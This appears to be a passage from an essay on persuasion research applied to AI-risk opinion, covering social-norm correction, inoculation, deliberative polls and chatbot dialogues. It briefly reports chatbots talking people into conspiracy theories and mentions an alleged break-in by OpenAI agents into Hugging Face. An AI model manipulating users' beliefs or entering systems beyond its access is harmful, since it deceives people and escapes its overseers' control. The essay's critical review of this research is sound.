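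It is uncertain how much of this applies to a scientist or an executive who warns about AI. Most people in the study had no firm opinion about ChatGPT's politics, so the attack didn't have to change one. Listeners already have opinions about Musk and Sanders, and one more accusation may change little. A lesser-known scientist is more like the chatbot in this respect and may be more vulnerable. The chatbot could also draw on broad agreement among economists about the six questions in the study, while AI researchers are divided about extinction. On the other hand, a person can answer an attack, or make a sacrifice that the attack doesn't explain. The attack in the study also appeared in a neutral-looking survey moments before the conversation, whereas one from Sacks or Andreessen would visibly come from someone with a stake in the matter.

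### Better judgement or a preferred answer

Researchers have developed several ways of helping people cope with rival claims. Campaigners can easily confuse helping people judge evidence better with making them more worried about AI, but either can happen without the other.

Testing people on both accurate and misleading claims can show whether training has improved their judgement or only made them more suspicious. Suppose people read ten claims of each kind about AI, and accept six accurate ones and five misleading ones. If they accept four accurate and three misleading claims after training, they have only become more suspicious. If they accept seven accurate and three misleading claims, their judgement has improved. Nobody can mark a forecast of extinction right or wrong in such a test, but many related claims can be checked, such as whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

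### Telling people what their own side thinks

People often keep quiet about an opinion because they wrongly think others like them don't share it. To correct this, a researcher asks members of a group for their private opinions, asks them to guess how many others in the group share them, and then tells a random half the true figure.

In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Most privately approved of women working outside the home but underestimated how many of the others did. Among the men who were told the real level of support, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of those who weren't told. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives in the first group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the second. The information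 let the men act on opinions they already held, which may be why the effect lasted.

A campaigner might try the same with AI. In September 2026, 61% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, and a Trump voter who thinks he is nearly alone in this might speak up on learning the figure. That would work only if Trump voters underestimate one another's concern, which the poll didn't measure. Only 17% of the same voters called destruction almost certain, and reporting either figure without the other would steer the audience, even though both are true.

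A conversation can also change how people see others without changing their own views. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American partisans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a member of one party or the other and either agreed or disagreed with them. When the chatbot posed as an opponent who agreed, the gap people perceived between the parties on the issue shrank by about 19% compared with people who had talked to an agreeing member of their own party. Their own positions did not change measurably. At least four weeks later, nearly all of the effects had gone.

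Kim and colleagues tested conversations rather than published figures, so the comparison with Riyadh is indirect. It suggests that news about what others think has the most effect on people who already agree and have some way to act. Such news doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, since a majority can be wrong.

### Warning people about misleading tactics

Advance warning, which psychologists call inoculation, is modelled on vaccination. People first learn that someone may try to mislead them. They then see a weakened example of the trick and an explanation of what is wrong with it, so that they recognise the trick if someone uses it on them later.

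The experiment that bears most closely on rival messages is *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), by Sander van der Linden and colleagues. They told some of about 2,000 Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and showed some of them a petition that claims thousands of scientists disagree. Some got a warning in between. They measured how far each combination moved people's estimates of the scientific consensus:

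| What people saw | Change in estimated consensus (points) |
|---|---|
| The 97% message | +20 |
| The petition | −9 |
| The 97% message, then the petition | about 0 |
| The message, a short general warning, then the petition | +6 |
| The message, a detailed warning, then the petition | +13 |

On its own, the petition had less than half the effect of the true message, but it cancelled the true message's gain when people saw both. The detailed warning, which pointed out that the signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, preserved about two thirds of that gain. The whole experiment took place in one sitting. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that a different form of inoculation, an online game, could keep working for three months if people were tested regularly, but wore off within about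 two months if they weren't.

Inoculation can also teach people to recognise general manipulation techniques without mentioning a topic. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short video advertisements on YouTube explaining such techniques, and within a day viewers were about 5% better at recognising them. This comes closer to improving judgement than a warning about one petition does. But one of the techniques was emotional language, and an honest warning that everyone may die is bound to be emotional. This training could therefore make people better at spotting manipulation about AI, or just quicker to dismiss frightening news.

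Whoever gives the warning also decides what counts as misleading. A safety group could warn people that companies selling a product will use the word "doomer", and an industry group could warn them that people seeking donations will tell scare stories. DiGiuseppe and Robison's message about Altman was, in effect, an advance warning. Every fact in it was true, but it made people slower to give up mistaken beliefs.

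### Citizens' panels and deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, organisers recruit a random sample of the public and survey it. Participants get balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with a moderator, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the same survey again. A citizens' assembly is similar but usually meets for longer and agrees on recommendations.

The best-known American example, America in One Room, brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend in 2019. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%. James Fishkin and colleagues found that participants still differed from similar voters who had not attended in how they voted about a year later.

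These changes are several times as large as any that a headline or party label has produced in the experiments on AI or climate. But producing them takes a weekend of each participant's time, and only those who attend are affected. Deliberation is in principle the most even-handed of these methods because the organisers don't choose the conclusion, though much depends on who writes the briefing papers and picks the experts. Being even-handed would be hard for AI risk, because one expert from each side can't show participants how the field as a whole is divided.

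In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative forum on AI for about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed how chatbots should behave, a much narrower question than whether advanced AI could escape human control. Meta, an AI company, paid for the forum, so participants who distrust such companies had reason to wonder about the agenda.

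### Arguing with a chatbot

Unlike a headline, a chatbot can respond to each person's own doubts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and give their reasons for believing it. A chatbot then argued against those reasons for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later, whereas the effects of most single messages fade sooner.

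The researchers chose which answer to persuade people of, and it was a good answer because the theories were mostly false. But the same method can also persuade people of false answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite later work by Costello and others in which chatbots talked people *into* conspiracy theories. So if a chatbot raised people's estimate of the risk from AI, that wouldn't be evidence that the higher estimate was more accurate.

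A version designed to improve users' judgement would have the chatbot set out the case for and against, answer questions about both, and leave the estimate to them. Researchers could then check whether people had become better at telling accurate claims about AI from misleading ones, as well as whether they were more worried.

The chatbot is also an awkward messenger on AI risk, because the company that built it has a stake in the answer. Users will discount a frightening reply if they think AI companies exaggerate the danger, or a reassuring one if they think the companies hide it. Attacks like those DiGiuseppe and Robison tested would be easy to make. In their experiment, the strongest attack also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.
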